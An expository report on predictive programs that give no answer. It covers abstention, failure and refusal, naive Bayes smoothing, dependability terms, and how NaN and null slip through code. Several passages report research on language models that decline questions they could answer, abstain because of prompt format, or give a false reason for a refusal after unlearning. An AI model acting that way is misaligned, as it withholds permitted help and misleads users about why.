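# When a predictive program has no answer: undefined outputs, abstention, failure and trust

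## What it means for a predictive program to have no answer

A predictive program takes a description of a case and returns a statement about something its user does not yet know. A weather model turns today's measurements into a chance of rain tomorrow. A spam filter turns an email into the label "spam" or "not spam". Usually the program returns something usable, but occasionally it returns nothing. The calculation may divide by zero, a sensor reading may be missing, the question may rest on a false assumption, or the designers may have built the program to return no answer when its guess would be poor. The user then has to decide what to do without an answer, and what the lack of one implies about the program.

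Programming-language theorists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have all studied cases where a predictive program has no answer, but they have worked mostly separately and used conflicting terms, so the terms need defining first.

### Programs as functions

The simplest model of a predictive program is a function f from a set X of inputs to a set Y of predictions. For the spam filter, X holds every possible email and Y holds two labels. The domain of f is the set of inputs for which f has a value. f is a total function if its domain is all of X, and a partial function if some inputs may have no value. The square root is partial on the real numbers because no real number is the square root of −4. Division is partial because it has no value when the denominator is zero. Many predictive programs divide somewhere, so they are partial functions unless their code handles zero denominators.

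An undefined output is awkward to reason about because there is no object to refer to. The standard fix is to add a new element ⊥, pronounced "bottom", to Y and set f(x) = ⊥ wherever f was undefined. The program is then a total function from X to Y ∪ {⊥}.

In domain theory, a mathematical account of what programs mean that Dana Scott began in the late 1960s, values are ordered by how much information they carry, and ⊥, the symbol for no answer, is the lowest. *Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2023) illustrates the ordering with a loop that computes factorials. The first approximation to the loop has no value for any input, the next has values only for inputs up to 0, the one after that for inputs up to 1, and so on. Each approximation keeps the values of the earlier ones, and the loop's meaning is the limit of the series. Because ⊥ carries no information, it contradicts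 no answer, whereas a wrong answer contradicts the right one.

The symbol ⊥, however, has different meanings in programming and machine learning. HaskellWiki's *Bottom* page, about the programming language Haskell, uses it for any computation that never completes successfully, whether it stops with an error or loops forever. In machine learning, a program returns the symbol as an output. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) adds a rejection symbol to the set of possible outputs, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) writes that symbol as ⊥. A caller can test for a returned symbol but not for the result of a loop that is still running. Here ⊥ covers both uses.

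### Coverage, selective error and fallback

A *missing answer* occurs when someone asks a program for a prediction and the program returns no valid one, whatever the cause. A *valid prediction* is a member of Y that the program produced according to its specification. A valid prediction can still be wrong, such as a forecast of rain for a day that stays dry. A forecast of a 130% chance of rain is invalid because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

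An output that sounds like "don't know" can also be a valid answer. The system of Abdaljalil and colleagues checks scientific claims against evidence and labels each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. "Not enough information" is an ordinary member of Y, and it is wrong if the evidence was sufficient. The system returns ⊥, a separate output, when its confidence in whichever label it reached is too low.

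To measure a program that leaves gaps, researchers usually pair the predictor f with a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the program answers case x and 0 if it does not. *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits this set-up to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Over n test cases, with eᵢ equal to 1 if the prediction for case i is wrong and 0 if it is right:

- coverage = Σ g(xᵢ) / n
- selective error = Σ g(xᵢ)·eᵢ / Σ g(xᵢ)

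Suppose a program receives 200 cases, answers 150 of them and gets 6 of those wrong. Its coverage is 75% and its selective error is 4%. Neither figure means much without the other, since a program can lower its selective error by answering only the easy cases. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) reported 2% error at almost 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted an answer as right if the true label was among the program's top five. Selective error is itself a partial function, which Abdaljalil and colleagues define only for coverage above zero, because a program that never answers would have a selective error of 0/0.

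In that literature, g records a deliberate choice. This report uses coverage in a wider sense, in which every missing answer lowers it, even one caused by a crash, because the user gets no forecast either way.

A *fallback* is the person, simpler model or safe action that takes over when no prediction is available. The information available to the fallback depends on why the prediction is missing. *When should we trust the annotation* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, notes that a system can keep a withheld prediction as a lower-confidence candidate for expert review. If the program instead fails because of a division by zero, it has no candidate to keep.

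### Six sources of a missing answer

- Undefined arithmetic: a program forecasts a shop's growth by dividing this year's sales by last year's, and the shop opened in January.
- Missing or invalid input: the blood-pressure field in a patient's record is empty, or contains −40.
- Input unlike anything the model was built for: a classifier of skin moles receives a photograph of a carpet.
- A computation that does not finish: a simulation runs until the number of infections reaches zero, and in this epidemic it never does.
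- A question with no determinate answer: a hospital asks how many days a patient will need to recover from an operation that the surgeon has cancelled.
- A choice not to guess: a spam filter puts the chance of spam at 51% and leaves the email unlabelled, because its designers set the bar at 90%.

A division by zero or an endless simulation yields no prediction without any help from the designers, but a program that classifies moles will reject a photo of a carpet only if somebody built a check. Otherwise the photo passes through the same multiplications as any mole and may well come out as "benign, 97%". Hendrickx and colleagues call this check novelty rejection, and list broken sensors, deliberately misleading inputs and gradual drift in the data among the things it should catch. They also explain why many common classifiers cannot do this alone. Logistic regression, for instance, learns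 how the label depends on the features but not which inputs are usual, so it cannot tell a strange input from a familiar one.

Designers can choose how a program handles missing input. In klaR, a package for the statistical language R, the prediction code in *R/predict.NaiveBayes.R* stops with an error if a whole variable is absent from the new data. If only one case lacks a value, the code predicts that case from its other variables.

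Some programs never finish, and no general method can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will. Engineers therefore set time limits, which also cut off some calculations that would have finished with more time.

Whether a question has a determinate answer depends partly on what Y contains. Hendrickx and colleagues describe regions of the data where cases with the same features have different outcomes, so more data can't settle which label is right. For example, before a fair coin toss, "heads or tails?" has no determinate answer, but "what is the probability of heads?" does. Changing Y from labels to probabilities makes questions like this answerable, but it doesn't help with the cancelled operation.

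The sources also overlap, as they do in the following example, which begins with an unfamiliar input and ends in undefined arithmetic.

### A worked example: the yellow square

Naive Bayes is a simple and old method of classification. For each class it multiplies the share of training cases in that class by the probability, within the class, of each feature of the new case. ("Naive" refers to the assumption that the features are independent of one another within a class.) It then divides by the total over all classes, so that the results sum to one. With two classes, plus and minus, and a new case x:

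P(+ | x) = P(+)·P(x | +) / [ P(+)·P(x | +) + P(−)·P(x | −) ]

*Naive Bayes and Text Classification I* (Raschka, 2014) gives a toy dataset of 12 coloured shapes, 7 of them plus and 5 minus. Among the plus cases, 3 of 7 are blue and 5 of 7 are square; among the minus cases, 3 of 5 are blue and 3 of 5 are square. For a blue square, the score for plus is 7/12 × 3/7 × 5/7 ≈ 0.179 and the score for minus is 5/12 × 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.150. Dividing 0.179 by the total of 0.329 gives a 54% probability of plus.

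Now take a yellow square. No training case is yellow, in either class:

- score for plus: 7/12 × 0/7 × 5/7 = 0
- score for minus: 5/12 × 0/5 × 3/5 = 0
- P(+ | yellow square) = 0 / (0 + 0)

The program has no value to return. It has evidence about squares, but multiplying by the zero for yellow cancels it. *An Improved Naive Bayes Classifier-based Noise Detection Technique* (2017) describes the same effect in data on phone calls, where one attribute value that never occurred in training makes the whole product zero, whatever the other attributes are.

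The usual remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds one to every count. If a feature has K possible values, a value that occurs N times among M cases gets the probability (N + 1)/(M + K) in place of N/M. Raschka's example allows four colours and two shapes, so, leaving the class shares as they were:

- score for plus: 7/12 × 1/11 × 6/9 ≈ 0.0354
- score for minus: 5/12 × 1/9 × 4/7 ≈ 0.0265
- P(+ | yellow square) ≈ 0.0354 / 0.0618 ≈ 57%

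The same program on the same 12 shapes now returns a plausible-looking number, although it has no new data about yellow. *Naive Bayes Classification for Subset Selection* (2017) explains that adding the ones amounts to assuming that each possible value had already appeared exactly once before any data came in. In this example, one imaginary yellow case carries more weight among 5 minus cases than among 7 plus cases, so yellow counts as mild evidence for minus only because the minus class is smaller.

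Smoothing is only one of the available choices, and the others give other outputs for the same yellow square:

| Treatment of the unseen colour | Output |
|---|---|
| No smoothing, report the probability | 0/0, undefined |
| No smoothing, report "plus" if its score is at least as high as the score for minus | "plus" |
| Add a millionth to every count | 54% plus |
| Add one to every count | 57% plus |
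| Leave colour out and use shape alone | 62.5% plus |

The decision rule in Raschka reports only a label, so it never needs the division. It chooses "plus" when the score for plus is at least as high as the other, so two scores of zero produce "plus" with no sign of the tie. klaR's code leaves out any value that was absent from the training data, here the colour, and issues a warning. For count data, *naive_bayes.py* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, adds one by default, so a user who never changes the setting gets a probability and has no reason to think about the missing value.

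There is a good case for smoothing because seven plus shapes are a very small sample. If one plus shape in ten were yellow, a sample of seven would still contain no yellow about 48% of the time. Reading 0 out of 7 as "impossible" is a bad estimate, and discarding the evidence about shape because of it makes things worse. But sometimes we know that a value is impossible. *Naive Bayes Classification for Subset Selection* forbids one value outright and has to leave it out of K so that smoothing does not treat it as merely unseen.

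Smoothing can hide a lack of data. With smoothing, the factors for blue are 4/11 and 4/9, which are in the same ratio as 1/11 and 1/9, so the blue square also comes out at 57%. The program gives the same output in both cases, although the figure for the blue square is based on six blue shapes and the other is based on none.

An undefined output can misrepresent the data, because a program may return one even when the data clearly support a prediction. In 2007 a user of R complained that a naive Bayes program returned NaN ("not a number", the standard code for an undefined numerical result) for every prediction on certain datasets. Kuhn (2007), in *naiveBayes other than e1071*, traced the problem in the user's data to features such as one that took a single value in all 2,412 cases of one class and a different single value in all 481 cases of the other. The program fitted a bell curve with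 zero width to each class, the density at that value became infinite, and the final division produced NaN. The calculation therefore failed on a feature that separated the two classes perfectly.

Whether a program reports ignorance as "undefined" or as a probability therefore depends on an engineering choice, often a default that nobody examined, and an undefined result may have nothing to do with ignorance. How should a program and its users handle a missing answer? And should a missing answer be held against the tool, given that its designers could have avoided it by adding one to every count?

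## The difference between abstaining, failing and refusing

A missing answer counts against a tool only if the tool should have given one. A spam filter that leaves an email unlabelled at 51% confidence is working as its designers intended, but a naive Bayes program that returns NaN on data it could have separated perfectly is not. Engineers of dependable computer systems have terms for this difference, and most of these terms also apply to predictive programs.

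### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and the system delivers correct service when its behaviour carries out that function.

- A *failure* is the event in which the service departs from correct service.
- An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
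- A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error.

In the naive Bayes program that returned NaN, the fault was the lack of a check for bell curves of zero width. It lay dormant until a user supplied a feature that produced one. The resulting infinite density was an error, and the NaN that reached the user was a failure. Many errors never become failures. If the program had dropped that feature before dividing, the user would have received a prediction.

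Other fields use "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which an error can be a human action and a fault is its manifestation in the software, so the error comes before the fault rather than after it. In both vocabularies, "failure" means that the system does not do what it should.

Avižienis and colleagues then sort failures by what goes wrong:

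- Content failure: the information is wrong, as with a 130% chance of rain.
- Timing failure: the information comes too early or too late.
- Halt: the service stops. If nothing at all reaches the user, the failure is silent.
- Erratic failure: content and timing are both wrong, and the system keeps producing output.

A failure of any of these types is signalled if the system detects the problem and warns the user. If the system doesn't detect the problem, the failure is unsignalled and the user goes on treating the output as valid. The detector can also raise a false alarm when the service is fine.

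These classes are still in use. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the content and timing classes to AI agents that call outside software. It counts an error message in place of a result as a failure, because the call should have returned a result. But none of the classes describes a program that works properly and declines to answer, so that case needs a separate test.

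### Three conditions for an abstention

A missing answer is an abstention if it meets three conditions:

1. The specification allows the program to return no prediction when it lacks a good enough one.
2. The mechanism that withheld the prediction worked.
3. The receiver, whether a person or another program, can tell the output from a prediction.

The spam filter passes if its specification sets a 90% threshold, the filter applies it, and the user sees an email marked as unlabelled. But each condition is open to dispute, and the first looks easy to cheat.

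### What the specification allows

Suppose a program crashes on 3% of its cases, and its designer then adds "The program may return no prediction" to the documentation. The crashes now fall within its documented behavior, so the program appears to have improved even though its code hasn't changed.

Avižienis and colleagues rule this out by measuring failure against the system's function, not its written description. If a service complies with its specification but is still unacceptable to its users, the specification contains a fault. They accept that failures, defined this way, "can be subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise one only from its consequences. This is reasonable for an inquiry after an accident, but less helpful to a hospital that wants to know what will count as a failure before it buys a program.

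A written standard is easier to apply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), on AI systems that carry out long tasks, defines a failure as a violation of the service specification. For a program that may abstain, this definition works only if the specification sets a minimum coverage. If the specification requires predictions in 98% of cases, a program that crashes on 3% violates it, whatever its designer calls the crashes. The designer can lower the requirement to 95%, but the buyer can see the new number and decide whether the program is still worth having.

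Lowering a requirement is sometimes legitimate. Avižienis and colleagues use the word *downgrading* when the delivered system has less functionality or dependability than the original specification required, and they class it as a partial failure of development. But they also give an example of a requirement that was too strict to begin with. The first specification of a planned American air traffic control system allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundred times as much.

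A minimum coverage requirement doesn't distinguish justified abstentions from crashes. If the minimum is 90% and the program abstains for good reasons on 5% of cases, it can crash on another 5% and still comply. A program can also meet the minimum while leaving out a whole group. If children make up 5% of a hospital's patients, a program that covers 95% of patients might cover none of the children. A useful specification therefore sets a minimum for each group that matters and states the grounds on which the program may abstain. Whether a missing answer had one of those grounds depends on the mechanism that produced it.

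### Whether the mechanism worked

The mechanism works only if the program withholds predictions in the cases the specification describes, and does so because of the features that make the specification apply. Running its own code isn't enough, since every program does that. Whether the withheld predictions would have been right doesn't matter. If the spam filter had guessed on all the emails where it was 51% confident, about half the guesses would have been right, but it was still correct to withhold them because the rule required 90% confidence.

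Forensic scientists have had a similar debate about fingerprint comparison, in which an examiner may report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Critics have proposed counting some inconclusive results as errors. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, reply that an inconclusive result is neither correct nor incorrect, because the examiner who reports it asserts nothing about where the prints came from. They ask instead how well the method distinguishes matching from non-matching prints (performance) and, separately, whether the examiner followed the method (conformance), which is also what the mechanism condition concerns.

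How easily anyone can check which part of a program withheld an answer depends on the program's design. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three designs. A separated rejector screens each case before the predictor receives it, so it is clear which part withheld the answer. A dependent rejector applies a threshold to the predictor's output, usually a confidence score. An integrated rejector is a single model trained both to predict and to reject, and nobody can separate the two effects. A language model that replies "I don't know" is closest to the integrated design.

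With such a model, the wording of a reply is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether language models decline unanswerable questions, uses a second model to judge from a reply's wording whether it is an abstention. This shows that a reader could recognise the reply, which is the third condition, but not that the mechanism worked. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) analysed 44 "I don't know" replies and found that some followed a contradiction in the model's reasoning, while others suggested that the model could solve the problem with more time. The same patterns appeared both when declining avoided an error and when other versions of the model often answered the question correctly.

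A better check is to change one feature of the question and see whether the output changes too. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions for this in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes it answerable. A working mechanism should abstain only on the ambiguous version.

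In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true/false questions, all of which had a true or false answer, and the models often chose it. When the researchers removed the option and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Models that could answer about a third of the questions and guessed on the rest would also get about 66%, so many of the abstentions may have been sensible. But some were not, and resulted from the format of the question. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, though this is hard to interpret because one model's response described its use of "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

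### Whether the receiver can tell

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after one program reported that it had no answer and another treated that report as data. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measured its attitude and movement, tried to store a number too large for a 16-bit integer. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The system declared a failure and sent a diagnostic bit pattern, as specified. The main computer interpreted the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

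An engineer with the manual could have recognised the pattern, but the main computer had no rule for it. The same output can therefore be an abstention in one installation and an undetected failure in another, depending on whether the receiver can recognise it.

If a weather service documents its code for "no forecast" and a phone app displays that code as a temperature, the app is at fault and should be repaired. The user has still received a wrong temperature with no warning.

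Recognising the message alone would not have saved the rocket, because the main computer would still have needed attitude data. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, from the European Space Agency, includes a call for sensors never to stop sending best-effort data. Where no fallback exists, the specification may have to rule out abstention.

### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and ruled out

A program may decline to predict because an input is unfamiliar, which Hendrickx and colleagues call *novelty rejection*, or because it cannot tell which of several answers is right, which they call *ambiguity rejection*. Ambiguity can arise because identical cases have different outcomes or because the model is too limited. For example, a straight line cannot separate two classes whose true boundary is curved, however many training cases the program receives.

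Ambiguity concerns P(y | x), the chance of each answer given the case, and novelty concerns P(x), the chance of meeting such a case. Naive Bayes estimates both, since P(x) is the denominator of its formula. With smoothing, the blue square and the yellow square were both 57% plus, so they are equally ambiguous. But the denominator is about 0.247 for the blue square and 0.062 for the yellow one, so the model assigns blue squares about four times the probability. A designer could catch the yellow square by setting a threshold on the denominator, which the program already computes and then divides out. Without smoothing, the denominator was zero, so the undefined 0/0 served as a rough sign of novelty.

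*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) describes cases that are familiar and have enough data. Suppose 100 people are identical on every recorded variable, and 51 of them have the trait that the program must predict. The program may answer only "yes" or "no" and must treat identical people alike, so it will be wrong about 49 people if it answers "yes" and 51 if it answers "no".

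Their program tests each label by checking whether a new sample of the same size could plausibly consist of that label alone. In a group of six people, three of whom have the trait, the chance that a new six would contain nobody with it is about 5%. Both labels pass the test, and the program chooses between them using evidence from broader groups. In the group of 100, the corresponding chance is below one in a billion billion for either label. This rules out every permitted prediction, so the program abstains.

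Hendrickx and colleagues would already count the group of 100 as ambiguous, since their category includes overlapping classes. It is still worth distinguishing from the group of six because the remedies differ. More data might settle the smaller group, but more data of the same kind would only confirm the even split in the larger one. A new variable that divides the larger group would help, as would allowing the program to answer "51%".

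The test is also very strict. In a large group where most people have the trait, "yes" would usually be right, but the test can rule it out because a sample in which everyone has the trait is implausible. The program abstained for 50.4% of people in a standard dataset about incomes, compared with 9.6% in one on reoffending and 11.3% in one on bank marketing. On the income data, it could not meet a specification that required at least 60% coverage. The designers would have to find better variables, allow probabilities as answers, or relax the test.

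### Refusals

A program refuses when it withholds an answer because of a rule about what it may say. Research on language models often groups refusals and abstentions together. Itai and colleagues adopt a definition of abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and list three causes: an ambiguous query, missing knowledge, and conflict with human values. Only the last is a cause of refusal in the sense used here.

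Grouping all unanswered queries under one heading makes them easy to count, but it hides information the user needs to decide what to do next. An abstention suggests that the case may be hard, unfamiliar or badly posed, so more data or a better model may help. A refusal suggests that a rule prevents the program from giving the answer. The user then has to find someone with the authority to release it, because more data or a better model would not change the rule.

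Abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety are also partly distinct inside language models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one prompt that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable counterpart to each. In all six models tested, abstaining and refusing shared a large part of their internal signal. They differed mainly in the later layers, where abstaining aligned with uncertainty and refusing with policy. The researchers kept only prompts on which every model behaved as intended, so the finding describes clear cases.

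Itai and colleagues found a similar overlap when they intervened on a model's internal state. Pushing it towards one kind of declining also changed the other kinds. This matters for the mechanism condition because training a model to refuse harmful requests might also make it say "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

The wording of a reply can hide whether a program is abstaining, failing or refusing. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) concerns unlearning, which tries to stop a trained model from giving out particular knowledge. It lists stock replies for this purpose, including "I haven't learned about that topic." If the model still has the knowledge, that reply is a refusal that gives a false reason.

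### Hard cases

Suppose a program crashes during a calculation, and a wrapper, a few lines of code around it, catches the crash and prints "unable to predict". This message reports a failure, even if the specification allows it and any reader can tell it from a prediction, because nothing in the program checked whether a good prediction was available. The wrapper would print the same words if the crash came from a misspelt variable name. A check for a zero denominator before dividing is different if the designer included it because zero means that no training case resembles the current one. The program then withholds a prediction because of a fact about the case.

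The wrapper is still worth having. Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as a fault in the system that contains it, and a well-designed system can tolerate faults. If a second model takes over in time, the user still receives a forecast and the system has not failed.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, distinguish abstention from failure in a working system. Several language models examine the evidence for a claim in what the researchers call a hearing. If the hearing finishes without a verdict, they record an abstention, and if it runs out of time or a model's reply stays invalid, they record a failed hearing. With one small model in every role, 132 of 300 hearings ended in abstention and 2 failed. They score an abstention as "not enough information", which is sometimes the right verdict, and a failed hearing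 as wrong. When the system is used only to correct a single model's verdict, that verdict stands in either case, so the user sees no difference. The distinction still matters to the people who maintain the system, because a failed hearing points to something they can repair.

A program that abstains on everything is harder to catch, because any one of its outputs may look proper. It falls below any minimum coverage, and its mechanism doesn't respond to the case, but both defects show only across a series of outputs. Swofford and colleagues imagine a forensic method that reports "inconclusive" for every comparison. It has no false positives or false negatives, but it is useless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes the more general point that stopping can preserve safety but block completion.

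Milder versions occur in practice. One of the single models that Pavlíček and colleagues tested gave a definite verdict on only 79 of 300 claims and was right on 72% of those. A smaller model gave 203 definite verdicts and was right on 75% of them, so the more cautious model was not more accurate in the verdicts it gave.

The opposite problem is a model that guesses when it should abstain. If the specification requires the program to abstain below 90% confidence and it returns a label at 60%, that is an undetected content failure, even if the label turns out to be right. If the specification has no such requirement, guessing is not a failure. O'Neill and Costello found 126 defendants with identical records, 45% of whom reoffended within two years. Three standard models predicted that none of them would, which was wrong for about 57 people. The models had no option to abstain, so they met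 their specification, and any complaint should go to whoever left that option out.

An abstention can be correct but come too late. Suppose a fruit grower has to decide by six in the evening whether to heat the orchard against frost. The forecasting program correctly abstains because it has too little evidence, but does not report this until nine. At six, the grower cannot tell whether the program will abstain, is still working on a forecast, or has crashed. To prevent this kind of timing failure, a specification needs a deadline for abstentions as well as for predictions. Pavlíček and colleagues give each hearing 1,800 seconds and record any overrun as a failed hearing.

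The table applies the three conditions to these cases, with the spam filter for comparison.

| Case | Does the specification allow it? | Did the mechanism work? | Can the receiver tell it from a prediction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter leaves a 51% email unlabelled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abstention |
| Wrapper prints "unable to predict" after a crash | Possibly | No | Yes | Signalled failure |
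| Model abstains on everything | No, coverage is below the minimum | No | Yes | Failure, visible only over many cases |
| Model has the answer but a rule forbids it to say so | Only under a rule about what it may say | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| Model guesses where it should have abstained | No | No | No, the output is a prediction | Undetected content failure |
| Correct abstention arrives after the deadline | No | Yes, but too slowly | Not by the deadline | Timing failure |

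## How a missing prediction is represented in code and data

The main computer on Ariane 5 had no rule for telling a failure report from flight data. Programmers can represent a missing prediction in several ways, and their choice largely determines whether the receiving program can tell it from an actual prediction.

Suppose a hospital program estimates the risk, from 0 to 1, that a patient will become critically ill within a day. It passes the estimate to an alarm program, which follows the rule "alert if risk is greater than 0.8". One patient's blood-pressure reading is missing, so the hospital program has no estimate for that patient. The table shows what happens if whoever wrote the alarm program never considered this case.

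| Representation | What the alarm program receives | What happens if it ignores the possibility |
|---|---|---|
| NaN | A special floating-point value | No alert |
| Null | A marker meaning "nothing here" | In Python, the comparison stops with an error. In JavaScript, null counts as 0, so there is no alert |
| Sentinel value | −1, which by convention means "no data" | No alert |
| Default value | 0.1, the average risk on the ward | No alert |
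| Separate status field | The status "failed" beside a value, perhaps 0 or the last good estimate | It acts on the value |
| Exception | No value, because the call ends in an error | The alarm program stops, for every patient |
| Option type | A container that may be empty | The program does not compile until its author deals with the empty case |

In most of these cases the patient gets no alert and nobody learns that the estimate was missing.

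### Sentinels, defaults and null

A sentinel of −1 lies outside the range of possible risks, so anyone who knows the convention can recognise it. If a program doesn't check for the sentinel and treats it as a risk, −1 will fail to set off the alarm, while 999 would set it off. A default of 0.1 looks like any other risk. It may be a sensible estimate for a patient about whom the hospital knows nothing, but nobody who receives it can tell that it isn't based on that patient's own data.

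Averaging makes sentinels harder to spot. Some archives of weather observations use −9999 for a missing temperature. If a station records 15 °C on 29 days of a month and −9999 on the remaining day, a program that doesn't exclude the sentinel reports a monthly mean of about −319 °C, which somebody will notice because it is below absolute zero. If the station has one −9999 in ten years of daily readings that are otherwise all 15 °C, the ten-year mean is 12.3 °C, which looks reasonable.

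Null avoids this problem because it isn't a number, but programs can still skip it. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, leaves nulls out of averages. If 5 of the 20 patients on a ward have no estimate, the query returns the average risk of the other 15. That average will be too low if the sickest patients are the ones with missing readings.

### Exceptions and option types

An exception ends the current calculation and passes control to the nearest code that can handle it. If there is no such code, the program stops. A crash is hard to overlook, but it can be dangerous. On a hospital ward, one missing blood-pressure reading could switch off the alarms for every patient. To prevent such crashes, programmers may add a handler that catches every exception and does nothing. The program then keeps running, but the failure goes undetected.

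Haskell and Rust have an option type for "a number or nothing", called Maybe in Haskell and Option in Rust. A value of this type is not a number, so the compiler rejects a comparison with the alarm threshold of 0.8 until the programmer has written what to do when there is nothing. If the programmer wraps the threshold in the same type, however, the comparison compiles. Both languages rank "nothing" below every number, so a missing prediction does not set off the alarm.

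### How NaN arises and spreads

A program can produce NaN even if no programmer chose to use it. The IEEE 754 standard, which has governed floating-point arithmetic since 1985, reserves some bit patterns for infinity and others for NaN. Dividing 1 by 0 gives infinity. Operations with no sensible answer, finite or infinite, give NaN, such as 0/0, infinity minus infinity, zero times infinity or the square root of −1. Some languages raise an exception instead. Plain Python does so for 0/0, while NumPy, its main numerical library, returns NaN with a warning.

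The operation that produces a NaN may come well after the original mistake. *FlowFPX* (Allred, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents tools for tracing such values and applies them to a simulation of water flowing over a seabed. With too large a time step, the simulation's map of current speeds had white gaps where the speed was NaN. The log showed that the program had squared a number of about −1.5 × 10³¹. The result was too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, whose limit is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so it became infinity. Elsewhere the program subtracted one infinity from another and got NaN.

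Most arithmetic on a NaN produces another NaN. NaN + 1 is NaN, and the sum of a thousand risks is NaN if one of them is. A programmer can therefore run a long calculation and check only the result. In *NaN-Propagation*, Sharpe (2025) uses this behavior to find which of a program's outputs depend on which inputs without reading the code. Sharpe took a program that estimates the weight of an aircraft wing from 38 inputs, replaced one input at a time with NaN, and recorded which of the 37 outputs became NaN.

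Sharpe also points out that the method can find dependencies that don't exist. The formula x − x is 0 for every real number, but a computer returns NaN if x is NaN. A NaN result therefore shows that something undefined entered the calculation, but it may still be possible to determine the correct answer.

### Why the alarm stays silent

A comparison with NaN can't return NaN, because its result has to be true or false. The standard makes ordered and equality comparisons with NaN false, so NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to 0.8. Two rules that give the same result for every ordinary number can therefore give different results for NaN.

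| Risk | Alert if risk is greater than 0.8 | Alert unless risk is at most 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Alert | Alert |
| 0.5 | Silent | Silent |
| NaN | Silent | Alert |

A rule that sends an alert if the prediction is greater than 0.8 sends none when the prediction is NaN, because "NaN is greater than 0.8" is false. A rule that sends an alert unless the prediction is at most 0.8 does send one, because "NaN is at most 0.8" is also false.

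The "unless" rule is safer where a missed emergency is worse than a wasted trip to the bedside. But this protection is easily lost. A colleague may rewrite the code in the "if" form, believing the two are equivalent. Some compilers also have a fast-arithmetic setting that optimizes code as if NaN never occurs, so they can make the same change or delete a test for NaN.

The protection can also disappear when the estimate moves between programs. JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, has no NaN, so JavaScript writes null instead. If the alarm program is also in JavaScript, it treats null as 0 in the comparison. Since 0 is at most 0.8, the "unless" rule raises no alarm. In SQL, comparing a value with null gives "unknown", and negating "unknown" gives "unknown" again. A query returns only rows for which its condition is true, so it omits the patient under either rule.

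It is better to test for NaN explicitly and show a third output, such as "no estimate, check the patient". Otherwise a nurse who hears the alarm cannot tell a high risk from an unknown one.

Testing for a missing value is easy to get wrong because NaN, unlike Python's null value None, does not equal itself. The data-table library pandas treats None like NaN, so a programmer who looks for gaps by comparing each cell with NaN finds no gaps. *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (Zhang, Cruz and van Deursen, 2022) includes this mistake in a list of 22 coding patterns that tend to cause trouble. The correct test is a dedicated function, usually called something like "isnan".

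### How a NaN disappears

Allred and colleagues divide the lifecycle of an exceptional value, meaning a NaN or an infinity, into stages. An operation *generates* an exceptional value if its inputs are ordinary and its output is exceptional. Later operations *propagate* it. An operation, commonly a comparison, *kills* it if it takes an exceptional value as input and returns an ordinary one.

Their main example is a function that finds the largest number in a list. It starts at 0 and replaces the largest number so far with the next one, unless the next one is less than or equal to it. For the list 1, 5, NaN, 4 it works like this:

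| Next number | At most the largest so far? | Largest so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1 |
| 5 | No | 5 |
| NaN | No, because the comparison is false | NaN |
| 4 | No, for the same reason | 4 |

The function returns 4, although the list contains a 5. The NaN replaced the 5 and the 4 then replaced the NaN, so nothing in the result indicates that either was in the list. The example is written in Julia, whose built-in maximum function returns NaN for the same list.

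This function uses the "unless" form, which was safer for the alarm. The "if" form (replace the largest so far if the next number is greater) would skip the NaN and return 5, the largest of the three ordinary numbers, but the user would still not know that a value was missing. So neither form is safe in general. Many classifiers choose the label with the highest score, which is the same operation, so a NaN among the scores can change their choice in the same way. The 0/0 for the yellow square becomes NaN in floating-point arithmetic, and the rule "plus if the probability is at least 50%, otherwise minus" then labels the square "minus".

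Neural networks can also turn a NaN into an ordinary number. Many of them use a rectifier, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. A rectifier coded as "keep x if it is greater than 0, otherwise return 0" turns a NaN into 0, and the network continues with that value, while one coded as "return 0 if x is less than 0, otherwise keep x" keeps the NaN.

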